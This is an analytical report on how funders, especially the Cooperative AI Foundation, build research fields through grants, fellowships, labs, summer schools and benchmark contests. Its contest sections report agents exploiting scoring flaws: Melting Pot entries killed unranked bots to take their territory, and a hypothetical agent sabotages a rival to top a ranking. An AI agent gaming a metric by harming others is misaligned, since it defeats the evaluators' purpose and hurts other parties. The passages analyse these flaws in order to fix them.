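The foundation's standards were high, and every proposal it funded in 2024 came with conditions or had to be revised. Several rejected proposals had promising elements, and reviewers encouraged the applicants to resubmit, but none did. Meanwhile, applicants with very weak proposals often took any feedback as encouragement and resubmitted. Strong researchers probably had better alternatives to revising a rejected application than weaker ones did.

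The foundation kept its funding standard but offered applicants more help in meeting it. From 2025, those who passed the first stage would get reviewers' comments before the final decision and could then revise their proposals. This seems the right response to the proposals that were never resubmitted, but it is less clear that the standard itself was right. When half the budget is left over, funding a decent project does not displace a better one that year, so the foundation gains by rejecting the decent one only if it later spends the money on something better.

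The process took a lot of time and money. Every applicant wrote a full proposal, and the foundation passed doubtful proposals on to the next stage and gave many rejected applicants detailed feedback. It hired contractors to help with the reviews, because outside advisers, most of them volunteers, were not always available. Two committee stages each added about a week. This work left senior staff less time for other tasks, perhaps including the search for better applicants.

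The foundation expected firmer decisions at the start to cut the resources it spent on the early stages by about 40%. It also went from four rounds a year to two, gave feedback to far fewer rejected applicants and moved decisions from advisers to its staff. It defended the greater risk of rejecting a good proposal too soon by arguing that exceptional ones are easy to spot. That argument suits the foundation and is hard to test, because a funder rarely finds out about the exceptional proposals it missed.

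Unclear scope probably explains most of the wasted effort but less of the unspent money. Clearer wording would have used up the budget only if many of the out-of-scope applicants had good, relevant projects that they didn't propose. A shortage of suitable researchers, a high bar for funding, and little help in reaching it seem to explain the unspent money better.

### Did the redesign work?

There are some early signs of improvement. The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of grants, last updated on 22 July 2025, mentions four grants made that year that it had not yet published. The foundation had therefore made more grants in under seven months than it made through its open calls in all of 2024.

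Some of that increase may have had other causes. At the end of 2024, the foundation was still waiting for revisions to two proposals together worth about £170,000, and one or both may have been among the 2025 grants. Interest in AI agents was also growing quickly. A better test would be the number of strong, in-scope proposals in each round. If that number rose, the redesign (or the growth of the field) brought in new research. If the foundation only received fewer irrelevant proposals, the redesign saved staff time but did little to change what researchers worked on.

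### What a $300,000 grant might buy

In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a joint funding call whose lower tier pays up to $300,000. Suppose a funder can give this sum to one of two researchers for a two-year project on collusion between AI agents. One already studies groups of agents, while the other works on the safety of single agents and would need six months to learn the new subject.

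In this example, each researcher costs $150,000 a year, including computing, and writes one paper for every year of work on the topic. The near researcher would have done half of this work anyway, and the distant researcher none of it. The chances of a paper being highly cited are the two extremes that Hill and colleagues found.

| | Near researcher | Distant researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on the topic | 2 | 1.5 |
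| Papers that would have appeared anyway | 1 | 0 |
| Extra papers because of the grant | 1 | 1.5 |
| Chance that each is highly cited | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Expected extra highly cited papers | 0.074 | 0.033 |

The distant researcher adds more papers, but the near one adds more than twice as many highly cited papers. If the funder counts only highly cited papers, the near researcher is the better choice unless more than about 78% of their work would have happened anyway. That threshold drops to 25% if the funder counts all papers. The funder therefore has to decide whether it wants more people in the field or the best papers it can get soon.

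The grant must also be large enough for the distant researcher to apply. Suppose this researcher has a one-in-five chance of winning $300,000 for a project on single agents, an expected value of $60,000. If the funder's topic is one standard deviation further from the researcher's work, Myers's estimate implies that applying for it would need an expected value of $240,000 to be as attractive. At the same odds, the grant would have to be $1.2 million, which exceeds the $1 million maximum in the joint call's upper tier.

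These numbers are illustrative. Using the extremes in Hill's study exaggerates the gap between two fairly close researchers, and Myers's standard deviation of similarity does not correspond to any particular score on Hill's scale. The example also leaves out the work on single agents that the distant researcher would give up.

Getting researchers to change topic might take less money in AI than in biomedicine. Many AI experiments need a computer and access to a model rather than a specially equipped laboratory, and researchers can often reuse their code. NIH scientists could also apply to a huge open competition instead, whereas someone who wants to study cooperation between agents may have only one or two funders to ask. On the other hand, AI companies pay well, and a researcher who could work for one may not be tempted by a small grant. NIH awards averaged about $1.9 million over their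 lifetimes, so quadrupling one adds much more money than quadrupling a $300,000 grant. The finding most likely to apply to AI is that researchers already near a topic respond first.

### Relabelling

Researchers can also respond to a call for proposals by relabelling, which means describing existing work in the funder's words. For example, an economist who studies auctions might replace "bidders" with "AI agents" throughout an old proposal. The economist gets a grant and the funder can report a new project in its field, but the research is much the same. Raymond Fosdick worried about the same temptation at the Rockefeller Foundation.

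Relabelling can mislead a study that measures similarity by comparing words, because new vocabulary looks like a new topic. Myers's data include two distances from an applicant's old papers, one to the call and one to the application. These did not match one for one, which might mean that some applicants stayed closer to their own work than the call intended. But a call covers many possible projects and an application only one, so the two texts would probably differ even if nobody relabelled anything.

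An applicant's reference list is harder to disguise than the wording of the proposal. If the proposal is full of the call's vocabulary but mostly cites the applicant's usual sources, a reviewer should ask what is new. The reviewer can also look for earlier drafts, code or talks that describe the same experiment. An applicant who has already done most of a project may still deserve support to finish it, but the funder should not count it as research that its call inspired.

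Methods alone are a less reliable guide to whether a researcher has changed topic. Linus Pauling applied his skills in structural chemistry to haemoglobin, so a test based only on his techniques might have missed a real change. A reviewer would also need to compare the questions he asked and the substances he studied before and after the grant.

The strongest test of whether grants change researchers' topics compares grant winners with similar applicants who were turned down. Suppose that before the call for proposals, 80% of the references in both groups' papers were to research on single agents. If three years later that share has fallen to 40% among the winners but only to 75% among the rejected applicants, the grants probably changed what the winners worked on. If it has fallen to 40% in both groups, the whole field was moving anyway. If it is still 80% in both groups but the winners'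 paper titles now mention multi-agent safety, the winners have mostly relabelled the work they were already doing.

The Cooperative AI Foundation funded only three projects in 2024, too few for such a comparison to be statistically useful. With so few, its staff could instead read the resulting papers alongside the same researchers' earlier work.

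## Laboratories, fellowships and careers

A researcher who changes topic for a grant may change back when the grant ends. The Cooperative AI Foundation's project grants from 2024 and 2025 last between one and three years, so a postdoc who works on one will soon need another job. If hiring departments want computer vision specialists, the postdoc has a strong reason to switch to that field.

A permanent post lasts much longer. A professor who takes on one doctoral student every two years will train 15 over a 30-year career, and some of them will train students of their own. The professor also designs courses, reviews papers and helps choose new colleagues. Once a university pays the salary, much of this work continues without the original funder.

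Project grants can be enough where such posts already exist. Warren Weaver relied on them at the Rockefeller Foundation, but mainly in established subjects such as biochemistry. A funder that wants to start a new discipline often has to pay institutions instead. *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* describes a $12 million programme to start a discipline that would explain behaviour through the brain. More than a dozen universities competed for six three-year grants of $1.2 million each. A university can drop the subject when its grant runs out, but by then it has hired staff and admitted students whom it may not want to lose.

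### What other fields suggest

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked for lessons for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. He mostly chose fields that had useful histories and resembled mid-2016 research on the risks of advanced AI. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others more quickly. He concluded that funders had tried most of the "obvious" ways to build an academic field, including workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these "often work".

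Research centers funded by foundations worked in bioethics partly because most American doctors did not want to spend time on the ethical questions that heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised in the 1960s. Philosophers and theologians took up those questions instead. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to pay for the Hastings Center, which hired researchers and published what became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser estimates that early funding for the field totaled $10–20 million.

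Teaching then spread the bioethicists' approach. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% did. Lecturers needed a textbook and could use *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by early recruits to the Kennedy Institute. Generations of doctors learned to discuss ethics in the book's terms.

Muehlhauser thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without the donors, but he finds the historian Robert Baker's account persuasive. Baker points out that in Europe, medical societies kept control of medical ethics and bioethicists had less authority. The same $10–20 million might have achieved much less in Britain.

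Building up American geriatrics, the medical care of old people, cost far more. The field already had journals and textbooks in the early 1980s, but it was small for a country with so many people approaching old age. The John A. Hartford Foundation gave up most of its other work to expand it, and by 2012 had made 560 grants worth $451 million. The foundation paid for research centres and training, and worked with its grantees to get geriatrics questions into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject even without Hartford money. Some of the grants disappointed, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the foundation's grantmaking sped up the field's growth.

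His account of the conservative legal movement in the United States relies on a 2008 history by the political scientist Steven Teles. The movement's early success was law and economics, which uses economics to analyse legal rules. Henry Manne, who raised much of the money, ran seminars that taught economics to law professors and federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. He also set up a fellowship for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows got academic posts. The John M. Olin Foundation later paid for programmes at leading law schools, which pressured rival schools to start their own.

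Other parts of the movement did badly at first. Donors paid for regional law firms that depended on local businesses, and those businesses dropped their conservative principles whenever these hurt profits. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for one of the donors that criticised nearly all of this work. He urged conservatives to compete in the universities and to stop chasing results that were easy to measure. Several foundations took his advice and moved their money, some of it to the Federalist Society, which organises debates for law students and lawyers. According to Teles, people came because the debates interested them, and the professional networks that later helped fill courts and government offices were a by-product. A funder that designs a meeting purely to recruit may therefore recruit fewer people.

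These cases cannot show how often the standard methods succeed, because historians write more about fields that lasted than about fields that vanished. Suppose funders paid for fellowships, centres and conferences in 50 young fields, and 10 of the fields survived. Someone who studied eight of the survivors and two of the failures would find a success rate of 80%, although the true rate was 20%.

Muehlhauser did include two fields that grew slowly: molecular nanotechnology, and cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. In both, advocates sought publicity before they had done much technical work and insulted scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. He is unsure how much this mattered, since the ideas may simply be wrong. Both fields still have advocates, so neither is an example of a field that disappeared.

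### Cognitive science: the institutions lasted, but the mix changed

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity, started a programme in cognitive science in the late 1970s. It funded universities to bring together researchers who studied the mind in different ways, and asked a committee to describe the new field. *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (Gentner, 2019) quotes the committee's 1978 report, which said the field's shared objective was to discover "the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and how the brain carries them out. The report linked six disciplines: psychology, artificial intelligence, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and anthropology.

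Cognitive science was already taking shape. Psychologists at Harvard had been meeting linguists, philosophers and computer scientists for years, and two AI researchers and two psychologists had founded the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977. Sloan was supporting people who had already begun to move into the field, as Rockefeller had in the 1930s.

In 2019 Rafael Núñez and colleagues examined whether the disciplines had grown together. Rigoli, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Where is Cognitive Science Now?*, summarise the study, which two of them had worked on. It used four kinds of evidence:

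- Citations in *Cognitive Science* from 2000 to 2018 showed that cognitive psychology increasingly dominated the journal.
- Most of the journal's authors worked in psychology programmes.
- Only four departments awarded PhDs in cognitive science, and psychologists were overrepresented among their staff.
- The 33 North American institutions with bachelor's degrees in the subject did not have a single required course in common. None clearly required anthropology.

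Núñez and his co-authors concluded that cognitive science had failed to become the coherent discipline its founders planned. A journal published eleven commentaries on this conclusion, several of them hostile.

Gentner denied that there had ever been such a plan. She asked two of the founders, Don Norman and Allan Collins. Norman said he had never believed there would be one coherent view of cognition. Collins had not thought about the question, and had only wanted a journal where people working on related problems could exchange theories. Both were recalling events from forty years earlier, and Gentner had sent them the critical article along with her question. But the Sloan report partly supports them, because the passage she quotes describes a common objective, not a common theory.

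Other critics attacked the measurements. Schunn found several flaws in how the study clustered citations, and doubted that an interdisciplinary field should aim for identical training programmes. Bender (2019) used other publication measures in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* and found more variety. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?’* that the field was thriving in both research and education.

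Gentner did agree that psychology had become too dominant. By her count, psychologists' share of the journal rose from about a quarter in 1978 to over half in 2008. She also cites Richard Cooper's finding that AI and computer science fell from 25.3% of submissions in the early 2000s to 11.6% in the late 2010s.

This drift matters more to a funder than the dispute over coherence. The journal, the society and the degrees have lasted for decades, but the balance between the six disciplines has changed. Gentner blames reviewers who insist that every paper include an experiment on people, and adds that researchers recognise excellent work most easily in their own discipline. The job market probably contributed too. With so few departments of cognitive science, most researchers needed a post in an older discipline, and many in AI went to work in industry.

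It is uncertain how much of this Sloan caused, because Núñez and his colleagues studied the field as a whole and did not compare universities that won Sloan grants with similar universities that did not.

### The laboratories at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) received the largest of the early grants in cooperative AI, $3.5 million from the Cooperative AI Foundation and its donor. Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* announced that Vincent Conitzer would leave a professorship at Duke University to lead the lab. His main post is in the computer science department, and he also has affiliations with machine learning, philosophy and the business school. Because the university hired him as a faculty member, he can stay when the grant money ends.

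Conitzer was already a prominent researcher in AI and game theory, so he would have continued his work in some form without the money. Carnegie Mellon also had its own reasons to want him, as he had earned his doctorate there and his former supervisor was keen to have him back. The gifts more likely affected how many people work with him. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced its grant, it advertised a postdoctoral position at FOCAL and encouraged students to apply for PhDs.

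The foundation made a smaller grant at Oxford, giving $200,000 to support Christian Schroeder de Witt, who works mainly on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in Jakob Foerster's new laboratory, FLAIR. The grant paid for one researcher in a group that Foerster was setting up anyway.

Both grants have links to the Cooperative AI Foundation's later PhD fellows. Of the 16 fellows it announced in January 2025, two belonged to FOCAL, one had been a visitor there, and Schroeder de Witt was supervising two more. Foerster supervises two of the 14 fellows announced in 2026.

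Three others in the 2025 group also had links to the foundation. One was supervised by Eugene Vinitsky, who held one of its project grants, and another worked for it as a research engineer. The third, Zora Che, had received a place on MATS, a research training programme. The foundation spent $34,147 on MATS places for Che and one other scholar, according to its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025).

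Half the group therefore had some earlier connection to the foundation or its money. This suggests that the laboratories were supplying trained people. If the foundation counts the laboratories and the fellowships as separate successes, it will count some of those people twice. The connections are not good evidence of favouritism, because outside experts helped to assess the applications and the best students in a small field often work with its best-known professors.

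Caspar Oesterheld's career shows how a laboratory's influence can spread. The Future of Life Institute's *Caspar Oesterheld* describes him as a PhD student and FOCAL's assistant director. By August 2026 he was at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and taught at the foundation's summer school.

### Who gets the fellowships

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024), reviewers found 30% of the 150 applications for the first fellowships relevant and of high quality. Of the 16 people who received offers, eight got the full funding package and eight got other benefits. In the same year, the foundation funded only three of just over 350 research grant applications. The foundation reported 240 applications for the next round of fellowships, 35% more than the higher of the two totals it published for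 the first round.

The fellowship mostly supported people who were already entering the field. At least 12 of the first 16 fellows had begun a PhD by the time the foundation announced their names, and the selection criteria favoured applicants with a dedicated interest in multi-agent problems. The foundation therefore cannot claim to have brought all 16 into the field. Some of these students might have moved to another topic without the fellowship, though, so keeping them could still be worthwhile.

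The foundation could estimate how many people its fellowship kept in the field by following the applicants it turned down. If 45 of the 150 applications were good and 16 of those applicants became fellows, about 29 good applicants missed out. If 12 of the 16 fellows (75%) and 18 of the 29 others (62%) still worked on cooperative AI in 2030, the fellowship would have kept about two extra people in the field, since about 10 of the fellows would have stayed anyway at the lower rate. That estimate might be too high, because the foundation chose the applicants who seemed most committed.

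### What the summer schools teach

Laboratories and fellowships affect a few dozen people, while summer schools reach more people for less time. Conitzer, Schroeder de Witt and Vinitsky, whom the Cooperative AI Foundation had funded, all gave talks at its 2025 summer school, introducing the field to possible successors. The foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025) says the field needs social scientists and specialists in complex systems as well as computer scientists who know game theory, and that the foundation tries to select such a mix. Sloan's experience suggests that a mixed classroom will not be enough if only computer science departments offer jobs afterwards.

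The schools also teach the foundation's way of choosing problems. In August 2026, participants designed research projects in teams. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) praises the winning team for applying importance, neglectedness and tractability, the three criteria the foundation uses for its own grants. A student who learns to choose projects this way may keep doing so under another funder.

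The winning project was about safe Pareto improvements, the family of bargaining changes that the Center on Long-Term Risk had planned to study. Team member Nathaniel Sauerberg had been a research fellow at the center and a visitor at FOCAL. The foundation began with a different agenda, but people who moved between these groups have brought some of the center's ideas to young researchers.

Training can also preserve priorities that a funder has since dropped. In February 2026, the foundation named as a fellow Prerna Ravi, who studies how AI can help groups of people work together and reach agreement. Four months later, the foundation and its partners excluded tools for this purpose from their joint call. The foundation had not abandoned the subject, since the August summer school still included a talk on helping groups find common ground. But a doctorate takes several years, so some students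 will always have started under earlier priorities.

The foundation's online curriculum, launched in 2024, could in principle reach far more people than the schools. Impact Academy India used part of it in a course on careers in AI safety. The bioethics textbook and the geriatrics questions were so effective because students were required to learn those subjects, but so far there is no such requirement for cooperative AI.

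### Posts and papers, or motivation?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees acknowledge that their reports mainly assess whether activities ran well in the short term. They judge the schools and retreats through surveys and review meetings. In its impact report, the foundation also says that many research grants are too recent for conclusions about their long-term effects.

| Activity | Counted so far | Participants' own reports | Better evidence of a lasting effect |
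|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | A professor at Carnegie Mellon and a researcher at Oxford; five of the first 16 fellows had links to one of them | None published | Graduates who get research posts in the field |
| PhD fellowships | 30 fellows in two rounds | None published | Fellows' papers and jobs, compared with those of good applicants who missed out |
| Summer schools | 46 people in 2024, over 65 in 2025 and 45 in 2026 | In 2024, 74% felt more motivated to pursue a career in the field | The share still in the field after five years, compared with similar applicants who did not attend |
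| 2024 retreat for senior researchers | 38 people | A majority said it had led to new projects or collaborations | Papers by people who had not worked together before |
| Curriculum | One outside course used part of it | None published | Universities that teach it every year |

Most of the counted results are only numbers of people supported. The evidence for Henry Manne's programme was stronger, because 16 of its 33 fellows had academic posts. The first cooperative AI fellows have had less than two years to get such posts, so a comparable figure will take time.

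The claim that a retreat started new collaborations is easier to check than a claim about motivation, because the foundation could ask participants to name the projects and then look for papers a few years later. Some of those projects would probably have happened anyway, since the foundation invites people who already work on similar problems.

Much of this activity still depends on donations. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* shows that donations made up £2.36 million of the foundation's £2.37 million income in 2024. Most of that year's money came from Macroscopic Ventures, which has promised $11.4 million over four years. At the end of 2024, the foundation had reserves of £2.7 million, enough for about 19 months at that year's rate of spending. If the donations stopped, the summer schools and new fellowships would probably end once the reserves ran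 out. Conitzer could keep his professorship and continue taking students, but he would be free to have them work on other topics.

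## How shared tests and contests make methods standard

A funder that pays for a professor's post reaches that professor's students. If it pays for a shared test, it can also influence researchers it never funds, because they will use the test to compare their results with other people's.

If the funder published each agent's average profit in the simulated market for pricing agents mentioned earlier, every team would have a comparable number. Reviewers would come to expect that number in papers, and the funder could see whether the agents it pays for are improving. A lawyer who studies how to prove collusion in court would have no agent to enter, so that work would become harder to publish in the same places and harder to fund.

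Machine-learning researchers call a shared test a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a problem, a standard dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation, a measure of success, and a public leaderboard.

### DARPA's speech contests

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, at first funded AI with few conditions. It gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and for three decades leading researchers there, at Carnegie Mellon and at Stanford received grants of $2–3 million every year. According to a DARPA-commissioned history cited in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), the agency's programme managers in the 1980s often could not assess the work they were funding, so they watched how confident the speakers seemed and how much they sweated.

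Speech recognition had an especially poor reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline". In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Every team would write software to transcribe the same recordings, which no team had heard before, and DARPA would count the words each got right. The winner would get the grant, but all the teams would have to share their methods.

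Charles Wayne, another programme manager, ran the first contest in 1987 between two systems. Carnegie Mellon's system relied on rules. The company BBN Technologies used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from examples which words probably produced a series of sounds. BBN won narrowly. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical model won decisively. John Makhoul, who helped build it, recalled that linguists had dismissed the method as "dumb engineering".

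The score was crude, since a trivial word counted as much as one that changed the meaning of a sentence. But it settled an argument that years of debate had not. It also gave DARPA more control, because the agency now chose the problems, divided them into tasks and invited companies to compete with universities. One researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again", but money was scarce, so people took part. The practice spread to information retrieval and computer vision, and conferences began to hold their own contests without DARPA.

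DARPA probably did more to speed up the victory of statistical methods than to cause it. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s and became practical once researchers had faster computers and more digital recordings. The agency didn't invent benchmarks either. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* dates them to the late 1950s, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, a graduate student, put online a collection of datasets that became a standard source of tests for machine learning. If a student could start this, the practice would probably have reached machine learning without DARPA. In speech recognition, though, rival teams agreed to take the same test because their DARPA funding depended on it.

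### From common tests to one dominant method

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking created the conditions for AI to be dominated by deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. They call the result an epistemic monoculture, meaning that most of the field works on one approach and judges it by one value, predictive accuracy.

The researchers interviewed 45 people, including the DARPA officials who introduced the contests, and consulted archives. They also searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords from five approaches. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, soon after a neural network called AlexNet easily won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. The number of papers on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share fell as the field grew quickly.

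If researchers need a record score to publish in the best places, the safest plan for their careers is to improve the current best system slightly. Once it became clear that larger networks scored higher, the safest improvement was usually a larger network. Other qualities received less attention. Researchers once commonly plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which favoured methods that learned from little data. According to Koch and Peterson, tables that show only accuracy have largely replaced those plots.

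DARPA held its first contest in 1987, but for the next 25 years researchers used benchmarks while working on decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks. So benchmarks alone did not produce a monoculture. Koch and Peterson accept this and add three other causes: graphics chips, very large datasets, and technology companies rich enough to exploit both. A revised version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, calls the relationship between benchmarking and deep learning a "symbiosis". Benchmarking favoured accuracy, at which deep learning excelled, and the networks' opacity made them harder to judge in other ways. This version is more convincing, and it gives DARPA a smaller role.

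Still, the two sociologists think AI made its most dramatic progress after it let outsiders set its agenda, and largely because it did so. Common tests showed quickly which methods worked and made it easy for newcomers to join. In their view, this narrow approach has brought the field closer to general AI than its earlier freedom did.

Some researchers doubt that benchmarks make a field conservative. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls that many colleagues looked down on deep learning until it achieved striking results on a benchmark they all understood. He thinks that without such tests they might have taken many more years to accept it.

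Machine translation supports both sides. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, yet statistical systems dominated for decades. Anyone with a new approach also had to match the scores of systems that others had spent years tuning. When neural translation became good enough, the same benchmarks confirmed it. A shared test can therefore show that a method has become the best, but someone has to fund the research while the method still scores worse than its rivals.

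### Melting Pot, 2023

The Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored a contest at NeurIPS 2023. According to the foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, one aim was to "build consensus on metrics for cooperation". Entrants worked in Melting Pot, a set of simulated game worlds that DeepMind researchers had published in 2021, so the foundation was promoting an existing testbed.

The contest used four of these worlds, each with seven to 16 players. In one, rewards run out unless some players spend time cleaning up, which benefits everybody. In another, players compete for territory. The third is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, similar to the game with the two shops competing for a single day. In the fourth, players share a harvest but want different crops.

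Entrants submitted a group of agents for each world. The organisers then mixed these agents with unfamiliar bots, sometimes with the entrant's agents in the majority and sometimes with the bots in the majority. The score was the average reward of the entrant's agents over 51 hidden scenarios. A score of 1 matched the best system the organisers already had.

Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare". Their score measured only whether the agents achieved their goals. To make it a measure of cooperation, they relied on having chosen scenarios where agents could achieve their goals while helping others.

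More than 600 people took part. Seventy-three teams submitted agents during development, 23 reached the final ranking, and eight of those beat the best existing system. The winning team wrote rules by hand for each world instead of training its agents to cooperate. The rules told the agents how to recognise their own group, avoid attacks and find the shortest routes.

The bots often did badly when they met high-scoring entries. In one recorded scene, two of an entrant's agents killed the only bot and then shared its territory. Trivedi and colleagues write that they had not expected learning agents to exploit the difference between fellow group members and the bots, or planned for hand-written rules. They concluded that they should have ranked entrants separately in each world and used more than one measure of welfare.

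*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later reanalysis of the results by five of the people behind that report, found that the top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios where cooperation was unnecessary, and that some lower-ranked agents were better at cooperating. The contest therefore exposed a bad metric but did not produce one that the field could safely agree on. That was probably still good value for $10,000 in prizes and up to $60,000 in computing and travel support.

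Other researchers have since adopted Melting Pot faster than its way of measuring cooperation. *CoDreamer* (2024) trains and tests agents on the original games and leaves out the scenarios with unfamiliar bots. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) includes such scenarios but lists none of the four games used in *CoDreamer*. Both papers can report results on Melting Pot, but readers cannot compare those results.

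### Concordia, 2024

The next year many of the same organisers ran a contest for agents built on language models. It used Concordia, another tool from Google DeepMind, which runs entirely in text, rather like a tabletop role-playing game. Agents write what they want to do, and a game master, also built on a language model, decides what happens.

There were five settings:

- merchants haggle over the price of fruit;
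- workers choose between striking for higher pay and earning a day's wages;
- friends try to meet at the same pub although they prefer different ones;
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders;
- contestants on a reality show discuss a series of dilemmas and then choose what to do.

Entrants submitted code that controlled an agent's memory, reasoning and prompts to the language model. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model, so that richer teams could not buy a better one. Each agent's score depended on its own success, but the organisers designed most scenarios so that agents would do well only by finding deals that also benefited others. They ranked the agents with Elo, the rating system used in chess.

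*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 197 people took part in the contest and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline, the "rational agent". Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for it.

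The organisers then had the five leading agents and the baseline play one another. The previous leader came last, behind the baseline, and the agent that had been fourth won. Smith and colleagues also ranked the earlier results in four other ways, and the eventual winner's position ranged from second to 13th. An agent's success can reasonably depend on which other agents it plays with, but the contest does not identify a single design as the best at cooperating.

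The foundation's account of the contest's purpose also changed. Before the contest, the page for entrants had again listed consensus on metrics among the aims. Afterwards, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* described the primary goal as building a community of researchers interested in cooperation between language models. That goal is easier to demonstrate with participation figures, and the foundation's impact report cites the contest's 197 participants and 878 submissions.

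### Winning by making others lose

Even a good score can create bad incentives once organisers turn it into a ranking. Caspar Oesterheld, formerly of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, explains why in the Cooperative AI Foundation's July 2026 post *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*.

Suppose four agents each play the other three once. Normally A earns 9 points in every match, B earns 10, C earns 8 and D earns 7, so B wins with 30 points and A comes second with 27. But A's designer notices that an agent can destroy 5 of its opponent's points by giving up 1 of its own. A does this once, against B, and wins the contest with 26 points to B's 25, even though A earned less than before and the two agents together lost 6 points.

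If the organisers paid a dollar per point, A would lose a dollar by attacking, so would have no reason to attack. Oesterheld calls this the most principled scheme but thinks it impractical. It would pay people just for entering, and much of the reward in a contest is prestige, which organisers cannot hand out in proportion to points.

He recommends splitting the agents into two groups at random. Each agent plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own. In the example, A and C might form one group and B and D the other.

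| Agent | Everyone plays everyone | The same, with A attacking B | Two groups | The same, with A attacking B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 (2nd) | 26 (1st) | 18 (1st of A and C) | 17 (1st of A and C) |
| B | 30 (1st) | 25 (2nd) | 20 (1st of B and D) | 15 (1st of B and D) |
| C | 24 (3rd) | 24 (3rd) | 16 (2nd of A and C) | 16 (2nd of A and C) |
| D | 21 (4th) | 21 (4th) | 14 (2nd of B and D) | 14 (2nd of B and D) |

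With two groups, attacking B only shrinks A's lead over C. If A and B were in the same group, they would never meet.

The split makes the results less informative, because each agent in a 40-agent contest would face 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders could also bring the problem back by comparing scores across the groups and announcing an overall winner. The organisers could publish only the rankings, but then nobody would know whether the second-best agent had nearly won.

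Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where an agent has few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much itself, and that complex games offer more such ways. Contests may therefore need his remedy more as their environments become more realistic. The Concordia final could have rewarded spite, because the organisers ranked six agents by how they did against one another.

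The remedy would not have fixed the problem in Melting Pot, though. The bots there were not ranked, so lowering their scores did not in itself improve an entrant's rank. Entrants' agents harmed the bots because doing so left more for themselves. To remove that incentive, the organisers would have to include the bots' welfare in the score.

### Did the funders change the method?

In 2023 the foundation sponsored a contest in multi-agent reinforcement learning. A year later it sponsored one for language-model agents, and by 2026 it and its partners were excluding most work on small trained agents in simple games. A reader might conclude from the foundation's announcements alone that it had moved the field from multi-agent reinforcement learning to language-model agents.

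The technology better explains most of the change. Smith and colleagues attribute the field's shift in interest to language models' growing ability to interact with people in ordinary language. They cite simulations of social life with language models, such as Sotopia, that other researchers had built before the contest. NeurIPS's *The Concordia Contest* describes Concordia itself as recently released, so the organisers were adopting an existing tool. Melting Pot's results may have given them another reason to switch. Trivedi and his co-authors thought hand-written rules had succeeded partly because the games were easy to understand, and it is harder to write rules for an open-ended conversation.

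The sponsors had more influence over how researchers studied language-model agents than over whether they did. Without the foundation, people would still have tested whether such agents cooperate, but perhaps with another simulator, another model and another idea of what counts as cooperation. Emanuel Tewolde, who contributed to the Concordia Contest and holds one of the foundation's fellowships, has since introduced his own benchmark, CoopEval. He explains in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that it compares mechanisms that could help AI agents cooperate. His work continues the move to language models but does not use Concordia's contest format, which suggests that no single test has yet become the standard.

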